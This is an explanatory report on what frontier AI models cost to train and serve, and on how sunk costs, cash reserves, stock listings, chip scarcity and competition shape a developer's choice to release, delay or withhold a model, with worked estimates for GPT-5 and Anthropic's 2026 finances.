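# Training cost and the incentives to release or withhold frontier AI models

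## What does a frontier model cost, and what counts as releasing it?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that ranks among the most capable when its developer finishes it. A small number of companies build such models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI (now SpaceXAI). They recover the expense mostly by selling access, either by subscription or by charging for each request a customer's software sends. Before earning any of this income, the developer has to decide who may use the model. It also holds most of the evidence on whether the model could do serious harm, so the company that needs the revenue is also the main judge of the danger. How much the need for revenue affects that judgement depends on what the money buys, and on what the developer can do with a finished model besides selling it to everyone or to no one.

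Developers spend money on experiments, the final training run, staff and inference. Experiments come before the final training run and show the developer which methods are worth using at full scale. The final training run is the computation that produces the model. Staff design and supervise both the experiments and the training run. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests, and each request costs money.

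### The final training run

During training, a computer adjusts the billions of numbers inside a model (its parameters, or weights) until the model predicts its training data well. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry from public evidence, estimates that a recent frontier run took around 10^26 calculations. If every person on Earth did one calculation per second, the run would take about 400 million years. Developers finish in a reasonable time by spreading the work over hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

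Developers seldom publish what their frontier models cost to train. One exception is Anthropic's statement, reproduced by Willison (2025), that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train. For most other models, the public has only outside estimates. The usual starting point is *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, June 2024), which estimated the cost of 45 models, each among the ten largest by training computation when it came out. It found that the cost of the final training run had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016.

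Their main method treats a training run as wear on expensive equipment. A developer that buys chips still owns them when the run ends, so the run should bear only the value the chips lost in the meantime. They lose it mainly because better chips keep arriving. In the full paper, *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (2024), the authors set this loss at 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, which leaves a chip worth about 72% of its price after one year. The hardware cost of a run is then approximately:

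*value of one chip at the start × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.32*

Chip-hours are the number of chips multiplied by the hours each one runs, 8,760 is the number of hours in a year, and 0.32 is the yearly rate at which chips lose value, derived from the 0.14. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 chips, worth $30,000 each, for 90 days. The chips cost $300 million to buy, but the run uses up only about $24 million of their value. Electricity is an additional cost, calculated from the chips' power draw, the cooling overhead and the local electricity price.

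The gap between those two figures is just as large in real cases. Cottier and colleagues estimate that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, cost $40 million by this method, and that the hardware cost $800 million to buy. A company has to raise the larger amount before it can start, even though training the model uses up only the smaller amount.

A simpler method multiplies the chip-hours by the hourly price that cloud companies charge to rent the same chip. It gave nearly the same growth rate, but its cost estimates were about twice as high on average. The listed price includes power and networking, and it also has to cover the cloud company's profit and idle machines. Most frontier developers don't pay that price, because they own their hardware or have negotiated private terms. Either method works for measuring the trend over time, but the rental method usually overstates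 the cost of a particular model.

The gap isn't always twofold. The latest single training run with a detailed public estimate is that of Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimated that the run cost $490 million whether the chips were rented or owned, assuming 246 million chip-hours and a rental price of about $2 per chip-hour. The chip-hours are the weak part of the estimate, because Epoch AI inferred them from xAI's disclosures about the previous model, Grok 3, and from vague public statements about how much more computation went into Grok 4.

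In 2024, Cottier and colleagues projected that the largest training run would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* puts the costliest known run in Epoch AI's database up to July 2026 well below that, in the hundreds of millions of dollars, or roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4. This gap is weak evidence that growth has slowed, because developers now disclose much less. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, notes that frontier developers have stopped reporting even how many parameters their models have. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts cost growth at 3.5 times a year, faster than the 2024 study did. This is roughly consistent with two other rates on the same page, which are that training computation grows fivefold each year and that a dollar buys 49% more chip performance each year. A billion-dollar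 run may well have happened already without anyone outside the company being able to show it.

### Experiments, staff and inference

People quote the cost of a model's final training run, but that is a small part of what developers spend on computing for research. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, listed shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had to disclose this spending. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates the cost of the final runs behind the models each company released and divides it by the disclosed total. The share was 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. The same calculation for OpenAI in 2024 gives 9.6%, or about $500 million out of $5 billion.

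The rest went to smaller trial runs, generating artificial training data, basic research, and training models that never reached the public. These estimates cover only three companies and have wide error bars. MiniMax's figure falls to about 12% without its video models, whose training cost is especially uncertain. Still, the final run was a minority of the spending at all three, even though OpenAI spent more than twenty times as much as either of the others and operates in a different country with a different business.

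In the 2024 study, Cottier and colleagues assumed that all the computing behind a model came to 1.2 to 4 times that of the final run. That now looks low, because the newer shares imply roughly 4 to 10 times. The two ranges are not quite comparable, since the older one covers work towards a single model and the newer one everything a research department did in a year, including its dead ends. But a developer has to pay for the dead ends too. A competitor that can find out which ideas worked may avoid many of those dead ends, and can then build a similar model for much less.

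Staff costs are the hardest for outsiders to see. Cottier and colleagues estimated that researchers and engineers accounted for 29–49% of the development cost of four models, including GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra. Much of that was company shares rather than salary, and without the shares the range drops to 19–33%. The table shows Epoch AI's more recent breakdown of costs for whole companies, in millions of dollars. The figures for MiniMax and Z.ai come from their listing documents. Those for Anthropic come from press reports of its projections late in the year and are much less certain.

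| Company and period | Research computing | Inference | Staff | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | 4,100 | 2,700 | 2,900 (with other) | – | 9,700 |
| MiniMax, January–September 2025 | 142 | 38 | 48 | 86 | 314 |
| Z.ai, January–June 2025 | 183 | 9 | 72 | 48 | 312 |

Inference's share of spending varies most between the companies, from 3% at Z.ai to 28% at Anthropic. Inference spending grows with use, so a company with few customers spends little and one with many may spend billions. Inference at any fixed level of ability also gets cheaper quickly, by a factor of about 13 a year since 2023 according to *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026). A developer's total bill may not shrink, though, because customers keep moving to newer models and using them more.

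Anthropic's spending on computing rose from $433 million in the whole of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Sacra, a firm that researches company finances, gives the exact quarterly figure as $9.863 billion and says it covers more than serving customers. A training run as expensive as Grok 4's would come to about 5% of that quarter's bill.

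### What the developer has already spent

When a developer decides whether to release a finished model, most of what it spent on that model is a sunk cost, meaning money that no later decision can recover. It has already paid for the final training run, the experiments and the staff, and those sums stay the same whether it sells the model or deletes it.

The chips lose only part of their value during training, about a twentieth of the purchase price in GPT-4's case. The developer can then use them to serve customers or train the next model, or rent them out. Inference, safeguards and customer support are also future costs, and the developer can avoid much of them by keeping the model to itself. But it would then give up the gross profit, which is revenue minus the direct cost of serving customers. On the reported figures for 2025, Anthropic had revenue of $4.5 billion and inference costs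 of $2.7 billion, for a gross profit of $1.8 billion. It is harder to establish whether any single model earns back what it cost.

Long contracts make it harder to separate past costs from future ones. In its amended share prospectus of 2 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed purchase commitments and leases of about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that the payments extend over the next two decades. The company has committed this money but not yet spent it, and more likely than not has yet to earn or raise it. Withholding a model would not cancel the contracts. It would only free the chips for another use, so the real cost of serving customers on them is what that other use would have been worth.

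Computing capacity that a developer rents at short notice is easier to give up than long-term capacity, but it costs more. Anthropic used $5.0 billion of it in the third quarter. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, describes this spending as the main reason the company went from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million within three months. The company plans to replace this capacity with cheaper long-term supply. That should lower the cost of each calculation, but it will also fix more of the company's costs before anyone knows what the next model can do or whether it is safe to sell.

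### From internal use to open weights

A developer has more options than releasing a model or withholding it, and they differ in who gets the model and whether the developer can take it back.

Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it. Staff may use it to write code or run experiments, and the company can switch it off at any time. Outsiders may not know that the model exists. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview went into internal use on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. The other options all begin with internal deployment, which normally continues after a release.

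In a restricted release, the developer gives access only to organisations it has approved. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 through one such programme, Project Glasswing. *The Compute Confession* (Pouladian, 2026) lists Apple, Microsoft, the security company CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation among the programme's partners. The developer knows who its users are and can cut any of them off, but it can't take back what they have already learned or made with the model.

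General release opens the model to any paying or registered user, usually through an app or a programming interface. The weights stay on servers that the developer or its cloud partners control, so the developer can still add safeguards, close accounts or withdraw the model. Withdrawing it doesn't remove abilities that others have already copied through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Distillation passes on much of the original model's ability at lower cost. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of distilling Claude on a large scale, and Denain and Wu cite its figure of more than 13 million exchanges.

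A developer releases a model with open weights by publishing its parameters. Anyone with enough hardware can then run the model and alter it, including by training the safeguards out of it. The developer can't withdraw the model because it has no control over the copies. In October 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the strongest open-weight model on the index of hacking and cyber-defence ability in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, at the level the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. If that lag persists, it limits how long a restricted release can keep such an ability from becoming widely available.

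### How developers describe danger

A dangerous capability is an ability that could cause severe harm, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software or helping someone make a biological weapon. Several developers have published safety frameworks, policies that state what level of dangerous capability would lead them to apply stronger safeguards and what those safeguards would be. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy.

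A capability threshold is the level that triggers the stronger safeguards. One of Anthropic's thresholds covers AI that speeds up AI research itself, which the policy describes as "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Rijo reports that in the prospectus of 2 November, the company warned investors that it "may imminently meet" this definition. Eight days later, in a further amendment, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold, which it had both set and assessed itself.

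Outsiders learn about such findings mainly from the system card, the report a developer publishes on a model's abilities, tests and safeguards. In the system card for Mythos Preview, for instance, the developer gives the date the model entered internal use and reports that it had first passed an "alignment review", a check on its behaviour that the developer itself ran.

Any test result also depends on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out a model's full ability with tools, prompts and repeated attempts. A model that fails on one attempt without tools may succeed with a debugger and a hundred tries. After the Mythos Preview announcement, researchers quoted in the newsletter TheWhiteBox took the software flaws that Anthropic had showcased, cut out the relevant code and gave it to small open-weight models. The small models "recovered much of the same analysis", and one of them had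 only 3.6 billion active parameters. The result is weaker evidence than it looks because the researchers already knew where each flaw was when they selected the code. In a large program, finding the right place to look can take most of the effort. A fair comparison with Mythos Preview would have required giving the small models the whole program and no hint.

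## Does the cost of training push a developer to release?

It seems natural that an expensive training run would push a developer to sell the result. Economists have a standard objection: a sunk cost should not affect a rational decision. If the developer releases a finished model, it earns revenue, pays to serve customers and bears some part of any harm the model does. If it keeps the model internal, it gets whatever the model is worth to its own staff. It has paid for training in both cases, so it should release when:

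*revenue − cost of serving customers − harm the developer expects to pay for > value of the model inside the company*

The cost of training is the same whether a developer releases a model or withholds it, so it should not affect the choice. Two developers with identical models should make the same decision even if one spent $50 million on its final training run and the other spent $500 million. More expensive models do tend to be more capable, and their capability affects the decision by raising both the revenue and the possible harm from release.

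Once training ends, the money spent on it is sunk and should not affect the decision to release. But before training starts, none of the money is sunk, and a company is unlikely to spend it without a plan to earn it back. The developer therefore plans the release before it knows how dangerous the finished model will be. By the time it finds out, it may have promised the model to customers and reserved the chips to serve them. Managers may also fall for the sunk-cost fallacy and release a model to avoid wasting what they spent on it. There is little evidence on how often that happens at AI companies, but training costs can push a developer towards release even if its managers avoid the fallacy.

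### How old spending creates new needs

A developer that spends more than it earns has to keep raising money from investors. The money spent on the last model is gone, but investors will look at what that model earned before they fund the next one. The amount the developer needs also keeps growing. If training costs rise by a factor of 3.5 a year, as Epoch AI estimates, a developer that spent $500 million on one run should expect to pay about $1.75 billion for a run that keeps it at the frontier a year later.

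In a textbook capital market, the cost of training the next model wouldn't push a developer to release the current one, because it could borrow against the next model's profits either way. Real investors know much less than the developer about how good the next model will be, and sales are one of the few pieces of evidence they can check. The pressure they apply varies. *How the AI Labs Make Profit (Maybe, Eventually)*, an essay written when investors valued OpenAI and Anthropic at about $900 billion each, argues that the companies were under little pressure to become profitable. But investors who will wait for profit may still want to see growth, and it is hard to gain customers without releasing a model.

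A finished model also loses value before release, because rivals keep launching better ones. In *Can AI companies become profitable?*, Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) write that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5 within three months. They compare frontier models to infrastructure that wears out quickly, so the owner has to earn money from it early.

### Did GPT-5 earn back its cost?

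OpenAI CEO Sam Altman and Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei have both suggested that each model earns enough to cover its own research. On their account, the companies lose money only because the next model costs so much more than the last. Sevilla and colleagues tested this on GPT-5, using public reporting on OpenAI's finances.

OpenAI doesn't publish results for single models, so the estimate covers all the company's revenue while GPT-5 was its main model, from 7 August to 11 December 2025 (about 127 days). OpenAI's monthly revenue passed $1 billion in July and reached about $1.7 billion by the end of the year. An average of roughly $1.5 billion a month gives $6 billion for the period.

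The estimate of inference costs starts from a report that OpenAI kept 33% of its 2025 revenue after paying for inference. On revenue of $13.1 billion, that implies inference costs of $8.8 billion for the year. GPT-5's period accounts for about $4 billion of that, in proportion to its revenue, which leaves a gross profit of about $2 billion for the period.

Most of that went on other running costs: about $1 billion for staff, $0.5 billion for sales and marketing, and $0.2 billion for legal and office expenses. OpenAI roughly broke even before paying for any research. It also reportedly owed Microsoft, an early backer, about 20% of its revenue, and that payment of around $1.2 billion probably gave it a loss for the period.

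The research bill was much larger. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that OpenAI spent $15 billion on research and development in 2025, about $5 billion of it in the four months before GPT-5's launch, counting from the April release of its previous reasoning model, o3. Even with this late starting date, GPT-5's gross profit over the roughly four months it had covered only about 40% of that $5 billion. At the same daily rate, covering all of it would have taken more than ten months.

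All of these figures are estimates. The 90% range for the gross margin is 25% to 45%, or about $1.5 billion to $2.7 billion on revenue of $6 billion. Even $2.7 billion is little more than half of the research spending. That spending is harder to estimate because research can't be cleanly assigned to one model. Work on earlier reasoning models probably helped GPT-5, and some of the research done before its launch will help its successors.

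Gross profit still falls short of research spending if the period is extended to include GPT-5.2, which replaced GPT-5 in December. GPT-5.2 helped bring in about another $2 billion of gross profit in its first three months, but the authors think its development pushed combined research spending above $7 billion, against gross profit of around $4 billion. They allow that three more months of sales might have closed the gap.

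They also revised the whole calculation on 6 March 2026, five weeks after publishing it. New information led them to raise their estimate of inference costs, which lowered the estimated gross profit. They cut the marketing estimate because it had included the cost of running the model for free ChatGPT users.

Much of the thin margin comes from serving those free users. OpenAI spent more than $8 billion on inference in 2025, but reportedly only about $4.5 billion of that went on paying users. Compared with the year's revenue, that implies a margin of about 66% on paying users. Goedecke, a software engineer who estimated inference costs from chip prices, also finds margins of 70% or 80% plausible. A developer that needs money quickly could therefore limit a new model to paying customers and earn much more on each dollar of computing than OpenAI did with GPT-5.

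A model that fails to earn back its research costs can still be a good investment, because it attracts customers, helps the company raise money, and the research behind it carries over to the next model. Sevilla and colleagues point to Uber, which ran up a deficit of $32.5 billion over 14 years before its first profitable year in 2023. This argument is reasonable, but it only partly supports releasing a model. A developer needs a release to attract customers and the investors who follow them, but it keeps the research lessons even if no one outside uses the model.

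### The price of a delay

The GPT-5 figures also allow a rough estimate of what a delay would cost. A gross profit of $2 billion over 127 days is about $16 million a day. Suppose OpenAI had found a worrying ability in GPT-5 and spent another 60 days on tests and safeguards, while a rival's launch still made the model outdated on the same date. OpenAI would have had 67 days of sales instead of 127 and lost about $0.9 billion, nearly half of the model's gross profit. Across the estimated range of margins, the loss would be between about $0.7 billion and $1.3 billion.

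This is an upper estimate, because it assumes that OpenAI would have earned nothing during the delay. Customers would have kept paying for the older models, which brought in over $1 billion in July. If revenue had stayed at that level, OpenAI would have missed only the extra $0.5 billion or so a month that it averaged after the launch. At the same margin, the delay would have cost about $0.3 billion. Older models can also be profitable. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, attributes a rise in average margins partly to customers moving towards cheaper older models.

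The fixed end date matters even more. If no rival model had been expected, OpenAI could have launched 60 days late and still sold GPT-5 for the full 127 days. The only loss would have come from receiving the money later, which at an interest rate of 10% a year would have cost about $33 million.

| What happens during a 60-day delay | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| A rival fixes the end date and older models earn nothing | $0.9 billion |
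| A rival fixes the end date and older models earn as much as in July | $0.3 billion |
| No rival appears and the whole sales period moves back | $0.03 billion |

Delaying a release is expensive when the model would earn a lot each day and has few days in which to earn it. The cost of training doesn't change this, and to that extent the sunk-cost argument is right. A model that was cheap to train but has many customers could therefore be harder to delay than an expensive one with few.

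The calculation leaves out some costs that could push the price back up. Customers who move to a rival during the delay may not return. The calculation also counts the cost of inference as a saving from waiting, which is right only if the chips have other useful work. If they stood idle under a contract OpenAI had to pay anyway, each day of delay would cost the full $47 million of revenue. That seems unlikely while computing is scarce. A company that pays extra for short-term capacity, as Anthropic did in the third quarter of 2026, has little reason to leave chips idle.

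OpenAI's revenue averaged about $109 million a day in the third quarter of 2026, more than twice the rate during GPT-5's period. If its margin were unchanged, the upper estimate for a 60-day delay would now be a little over $2 billion.

### Can a rich company afford to wait?

Anthropic's share prospectus, published on 26 October 2026 and amended several times since, shows a company in a much stronger position than OpenAI was with GPT-5. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that Anthropic's operations brought in $3.93 billion in cash in the first half of 2026. The company spent only $482 million on equipment and other long-lived assets, which left about $3.45 billion. It also reported a loss of about $80 billion for the same six months, but that was mostly an accounting charge, because Anthropic had borrowed through notes that convert into shares and the amount it owed on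 paper rose with the company's value.

Tully puts Anthropic's cash and short-term investments at $122 billion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, gives a higher figure of $131 billion on hand, out of $141 billion raised, and concludes that the company has spent very little of its investors' money. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*, found that Google and Berkshire Hathaway were the only companies outside banking that held more cash at the end of June.

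OpenAI, by contrast, took in $10 billion in the third quarter, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), and lost more than that. The table compares the two companies.

| Third quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17.0 billion | $10.0 billion |
| Growth since the second quarter | 47% | nearly 50% |
| Operating loss | $0.6 billion | $10.9 billion (adjusted) |
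| Adjusted operating margin | 15% | −109% |

The rows are not fully comparable. Anthropic counts the full value of a sale made through a cloud partner as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report. OpenAI's loss also excludes $2.6 billion of share-based pay, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), which adds that an operating loss is not the same as cash spent. Anthropic's loss includes $2.0 billion for matching its employees' donations, which also used no cash. These differences do not close the gap, because OpenAI lost $1.09 for every dollar it earned even before share-based pay, down from $1.50 in the second quarter.

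Anthropic could easily survive a delay. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, as Nolan reports, and operating expenses of $17.5 billion for the quarter. It could pay expenses at that rate for two years without any revenue. A loss of $2 billion from a late launch would use up less than 2% of those funds.

A rich developer loses as much gross profit by waiting as a poor one with the same customers. But a developer short of cash may also miss a payment, or have to raise money on bad terms because its best product isn't on sale. OpenAI is closer to that position. In November it was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and had put off any stock listing until 2027. Investors paying that price are buying future growth, so a late model could hurt OpenAI more in its next funding round than in missed sales.

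Anthropic also needs growth to meet its spending commitments. Tully counts seven computing deals in the original prospectus, worth $630 billion in total, and Anthropic can't cancel about 70% of that. By 2 November it had committed $895.4 billion, about six times its cash and credit. Williams calculates that annual revenue must grow to hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup this spending, but third-quarter revenue was equivalent to about $68 billion a year. Growth had slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Anthropic has enough cash to wait out one delayed release, but its long-term plan fails if repeated delays slow its growth.

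There is little evidence that wealth has made Anthropic more willing to wait. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that the company would slow its development only alongside the rest of the industry. Companies write such documents to avoid promising investors too much, so this is weak evidence of how Anthropic would treat a particular model. Still, it suggests that the company's willingness to wait depends more on what its rivals do than on how much money it has.

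### What a stock listing changes

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* (2026) had predicted in March that public investors would demand rising earnings and wider margins from AI companies. McQue (2026), in *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*, reports that critics expect the listing to test whether the company puts safety ahead of commercial success.

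A listed company publishes its results every quarter, which makes a delay look more expensive than it is. A loss of $0.9 billion, the upper estimate for GPT-5, is about 0.6% of Anthropic's cash and credit. But it would look large to investors who judge the company by its quarterly profit, because it nearly equals Anthropic's first quarterly operating profit, $974 million in the second quarter of 2026.

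However, they would have little power to punish the directors for it. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must legally weigh its shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. In an ordinary company, directors who turn down a very profitable deal for the public's sake may breach their duty to shareholders. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gives the example of Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022. Musk offered so much more than the company seemed to be worth that, in Gadinis's view, the directors had to sell, regardless of what they thought of him. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, uses the case to show the kind of obligation that the public benefit form is meant to prevent.

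Anthropic also limits the votes of ordinary shareholders. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that its founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of some directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company, generally has the authority to elect and remove the majority of the board. But Ortutay reports that the trust directly elects only three of the seven directors, while shareholders, led by the founders, elect another three. The trust nominates the seventh, but can't appoint or remove that person without the consent of a committee that the founders are likely to control.

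This structure lets the directors delay a model at shareholders' expense, but it doesn't require them to. As Gadinis notes, the trust can't make everyday decisions, and if it disagrees with how the company is run, it has to go through the effort of removing directors. The company also has wide freedom to decide what counts as a public benefit. Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, thinks the structure will really be tested when the public benefit becomes costly.

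Shareholders who can't outvote the founders can still sell, which can push down the share price. A lower price makes it harder for the company to raise money and hurts employees, who receive much of their pay in shares. On the other hand, a listing forces the company to disclose more, and Gadinis thinks this may be as strong a check as anything in Anthropic's own structure. Investors now have a reason to question early launches as well as late ones.

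### Why some developers give away expensive models

Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to use, which seems at odds with a need to earn back the cost of training. Most of these companies earn their money in another way or expect the release to help them compete.

Meta, which earns nearly all its revenue from advertising, is the clearest example of a company with other income. When it published the weights of its largest Llama 3.1 model in July 2024, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that selling access to models wasn't its business, so giving them away didn't undercut its revenue. A free model could improve Meta's own products and spare it from depending on a competitor's. Few AI companies earn that much from advertising. OpenAI introduced adverts to ChatGPT in February 2026, and *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports that by August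 they were on course to bring in $1 billion a year, about 2% of OpenAI's revenue.

A developer can also publish a model and still sell access to it. Running a frontier model takes many expensive chips and the skill to manage them, so many customers would rather pay someone else to do it. The Chinese developer DeepSeek claims a profit margin of just over 80% on running its own open-weight models, according to Goedecke, but that figure excludes research costs. Other firms can host the same weights and compete for the same customers, which limits how much of its research spending DeepSeek can recover this way. Some Chinese developers have less to recover. MiniMax and Z.ai each spent less than $200 million on research computing in the periods they disclosed when they listed their shares.

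Open weights can also push down a rival's prices. A hosting company that downloads a free model has no training cost to recover, so it can charge little more than the cost of inference. A developer with a closed model then has to lower its prices or stay far enough ahead that customers will pay more. Anthropic lost about $600 million of revenue to price reductions and discounts between the second and third quarters of 2026, and Nolan suggests price cuts by competitors may be part of the reason. Nobody has shown how much of that pressure came from open-weight models, and OpenAI was also cutting its prices aggressively in the same period.

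A developer that is behind has a further reason to publish. Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel (2026), in *Why Open Source?*, built a mathematical model of a race in which each developer chooses whether to open its AI model or keep it closed. A developer that opens gains something from outsiders, who fix faults, extend its work and improve its reputation with possible recruits. Its rivals gain too, because they can study and build on what it publishes. Each developer wants to be as far ahead of its best rival as possible, or as little behind as possible, so its payoff is:

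*its own progress − the progress of its best rival*

Given what other developers do, a developer gains by opening its model if its own benefit is larger than the resulting rise in its best rival's position. Whether that holds depends on who is ahead. In an invented example, three developers start at 100, 95 and 70 points of progress, and each would gain 5 points by opening its own model.

| | All stay closed | Only the last opens | Only the leader opens |
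|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 100 | 102 | 105 |
| Second | 95 | 101 | 103 |
| Last | 70 | 75 | 90 |

When the last developer opens its model, its gap to the leader shrinks from 30 points to 27, because the leader learns little from a weaker model. When the leader opens its model, the second developer learns much more from it, and the leader's advantage falls from 5 points to 2. So the last developer should open its model, and the leader should keep its own closed.

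Mladenovic and colleagues also looked for stable outcomes, in which no developer would gain by changing its own choice. If each developer must be fully open or fully closed, determining whether a stable outcome exists in which anyone opens is computationally hard in general, although software can solve small cases. If developers can open partly, for instance by publishing only the weights, a stable outcome always exists. The researchers suggest that governments consider a developer's position in the race when they encourage openness through measures such as the European Union's exemption of open models from some of its rules.

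The analysis shows when opening a model would be rational for a developer that cares only about its place in the race. It leaves out revenue, training cost and danger, and nobody has measured the benefits of opening that it includes. A developer in this analysis would publish a model that could help someone make a biological weapon as readily as a harmless one, provided its best rival gained little.

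Chinese developers fit the prediction that trailing developers are more likely to release their models fairly well. They publish many of the strongest open-weight models, and they trail the best closed ones by some months. Meta is an exception. Its Llama 4 models, released in April 2025, disappointed many users and left the company further behind the leaders than a year earlier, which should have made openness more attractive. But that July, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it opened, citing the safety risks of more powerful systems. Meta was also spending far more on AI by then, so it had more to lose by giving the results away. Safety and spending are both reasons to withhold a model, and an outsider can't tell from the decision which mattered more.

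## When does it pay to keep a finished model unreleased?

A developer that withholds a finished model gives up the gross profit it would have made, about $2 billion over four months in GPT-5's case. Withholding can still be more profitable, even for a company that ignores safety, if a release would hurt its business. A release may take chips away from work that earns more, or help rivals catch up. The model's usefulness to the company's own staff is not enough reason to withhold it, because they can keep using it after a release. Sometimes the developer can also make more money by using the model to train a cheaper one and selling that instead.

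### When chips are scarce

A developer with idle chips gains by selling any model that brings in more than it costs to run. When all the chips are busy, the developer has to take some from other work to run a new model, so the model needs to bring in more than that work did.

In this invented example, a developer has 100,000 chips, all serving an existing model. Customers would pay two and a half times as much for an answer from the developer's new model, but each answer takes four times as much chip time because the new model is so large.

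| Invented example | Existing model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Price per answer | 0.8 cents | 2 cents |
| Answers per chip-hour | 1,000 | 250 |
| Revenue per chip-hour | $8 | $5 |
| Running cost per chip-hour | $2 | $2 |
| Profit per chip-hour | $6 | $3 |

The new model would earn $5 per chip-hour and cost $2 to run, so it would be profitable on its own. But every chip the developer moves to it stops earning $8 an hour. Moving 10,000 chips for one day would lower profit by $720,000, so the developer doesn't release the better model.

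If the developer raised the price to 3.2 cents per answer, the new model would also earn $8 per chip-hour, and some customers might pay that price. Scarce chips are therefore a better reason for a small, expensive release than for no release. The developer could also rent more chips. If it could get as many as it wanted for less than $5 per chip-hour, it should sell both models.

In August 2025, a week after GPT-5's launch, Sam Altman told reporters at a dinner that OpenAI had better models, but "we just can't offer them, because we don't have the capacity", according to Roytburg (2025), in *Sam Altman admits OpenAI 'totally screwed up' its GPT-5 launch*. The shortage was plausible. ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users, and Axios' *Sam Altman: Never mind the launch mess* (2025) reported that a growing part of OpenAI's capacity went to answering requests rather than training. OpenAI could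 have freed some chips by serving fewer free users, who accounted for nearly half of its inference spending that year, but it would have lost some future customers. Altman also had other reasons to cite a shortage, since users were complaining about GPT-5 and he predicted at the same dinner that OpenAI would spend trillions of dollars on data centres.

Chips have probably become scarcer since then. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that the world's inference capacity, for a model of fixed size, grows 3.4-fold a year while demand at current prices grows about tenfold, so demand roughly triples relative to supply every year. The demand figure is rough because it relies on indirect signs, such as how much text Google's services process. The shortage should be worst for AI agents that read long documents or large programs. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's newest chips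 could together generate about 20 billion tokens (word fragments) a second in reply to short requests, but only 500 million in reply to very long ones.

Large cloud companies were on course to spend nearly $700 billion on new capacity in 2026, and *AI's compute wars* (Axios, 2026) reported that even this wouldn't meet full demand. But frontier developers use only part of the world's supply. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts OpenAI's share at 10–15% at the end of 2025, and the five best-funded developers together probably used less than half. A developer that badly wants more chips can often get them by paying more, as Anthropic did with its $5.0 billion of short-notice capacity. So when a developer says it lacks the capacity to release a model, the reason is often that the model wouldn't earn enough to pay for that capacity.

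Subscriptions make this more likely because a heavy user pays the same monthly fee as a light one. Parekh (2026), in *The Labs 'Live in the Future', and Fear It*, compared a 36-hour research run inside a frontier developer with the most that a subscriber on a $200 monthly plan could use in the same time. The run used 31 million tokens, worth about $1,250 at the highest list prices, while the subscriber could use about $125 worth. List prices include the developer's profit, so the run cost the company less than $1,250. Still, the company would lose a lot of money on a subscriber who wanted one such run a week.

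### When the model speeds up the company's research

A developer can use its chips to run a new model for its own researchers instead of for customers. This saves the salaries of people it would otherwise have to hire to do the same work. One researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) suggested that $100,000 of computing might replace $1 million of AI researchers' salaries. These figures were an illustration, not a measurement, but if they are even roughly right, few customers could pay enough to compete for the same chips.

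Selling the model to rivals also has a disadvantage for the developer, because it speeds up their research. Suppose a model saves each company that uses it two months of research. A developer that keeps the model to itself gains two months on its rivals, but if it sells the model to all of them, it earns revenue without gaining a lead.

Anthropic wrote in its August 2026 Risk Report that it was "strongly incentivized" to have its models substitute for its technical staff as far as possible, because such people are scarce. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a commentary on the report, includes the passage. In Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's share prospectus, the company makes AI that improves AI the core of its business plan and warns that it will lose to its rivals without such AI.

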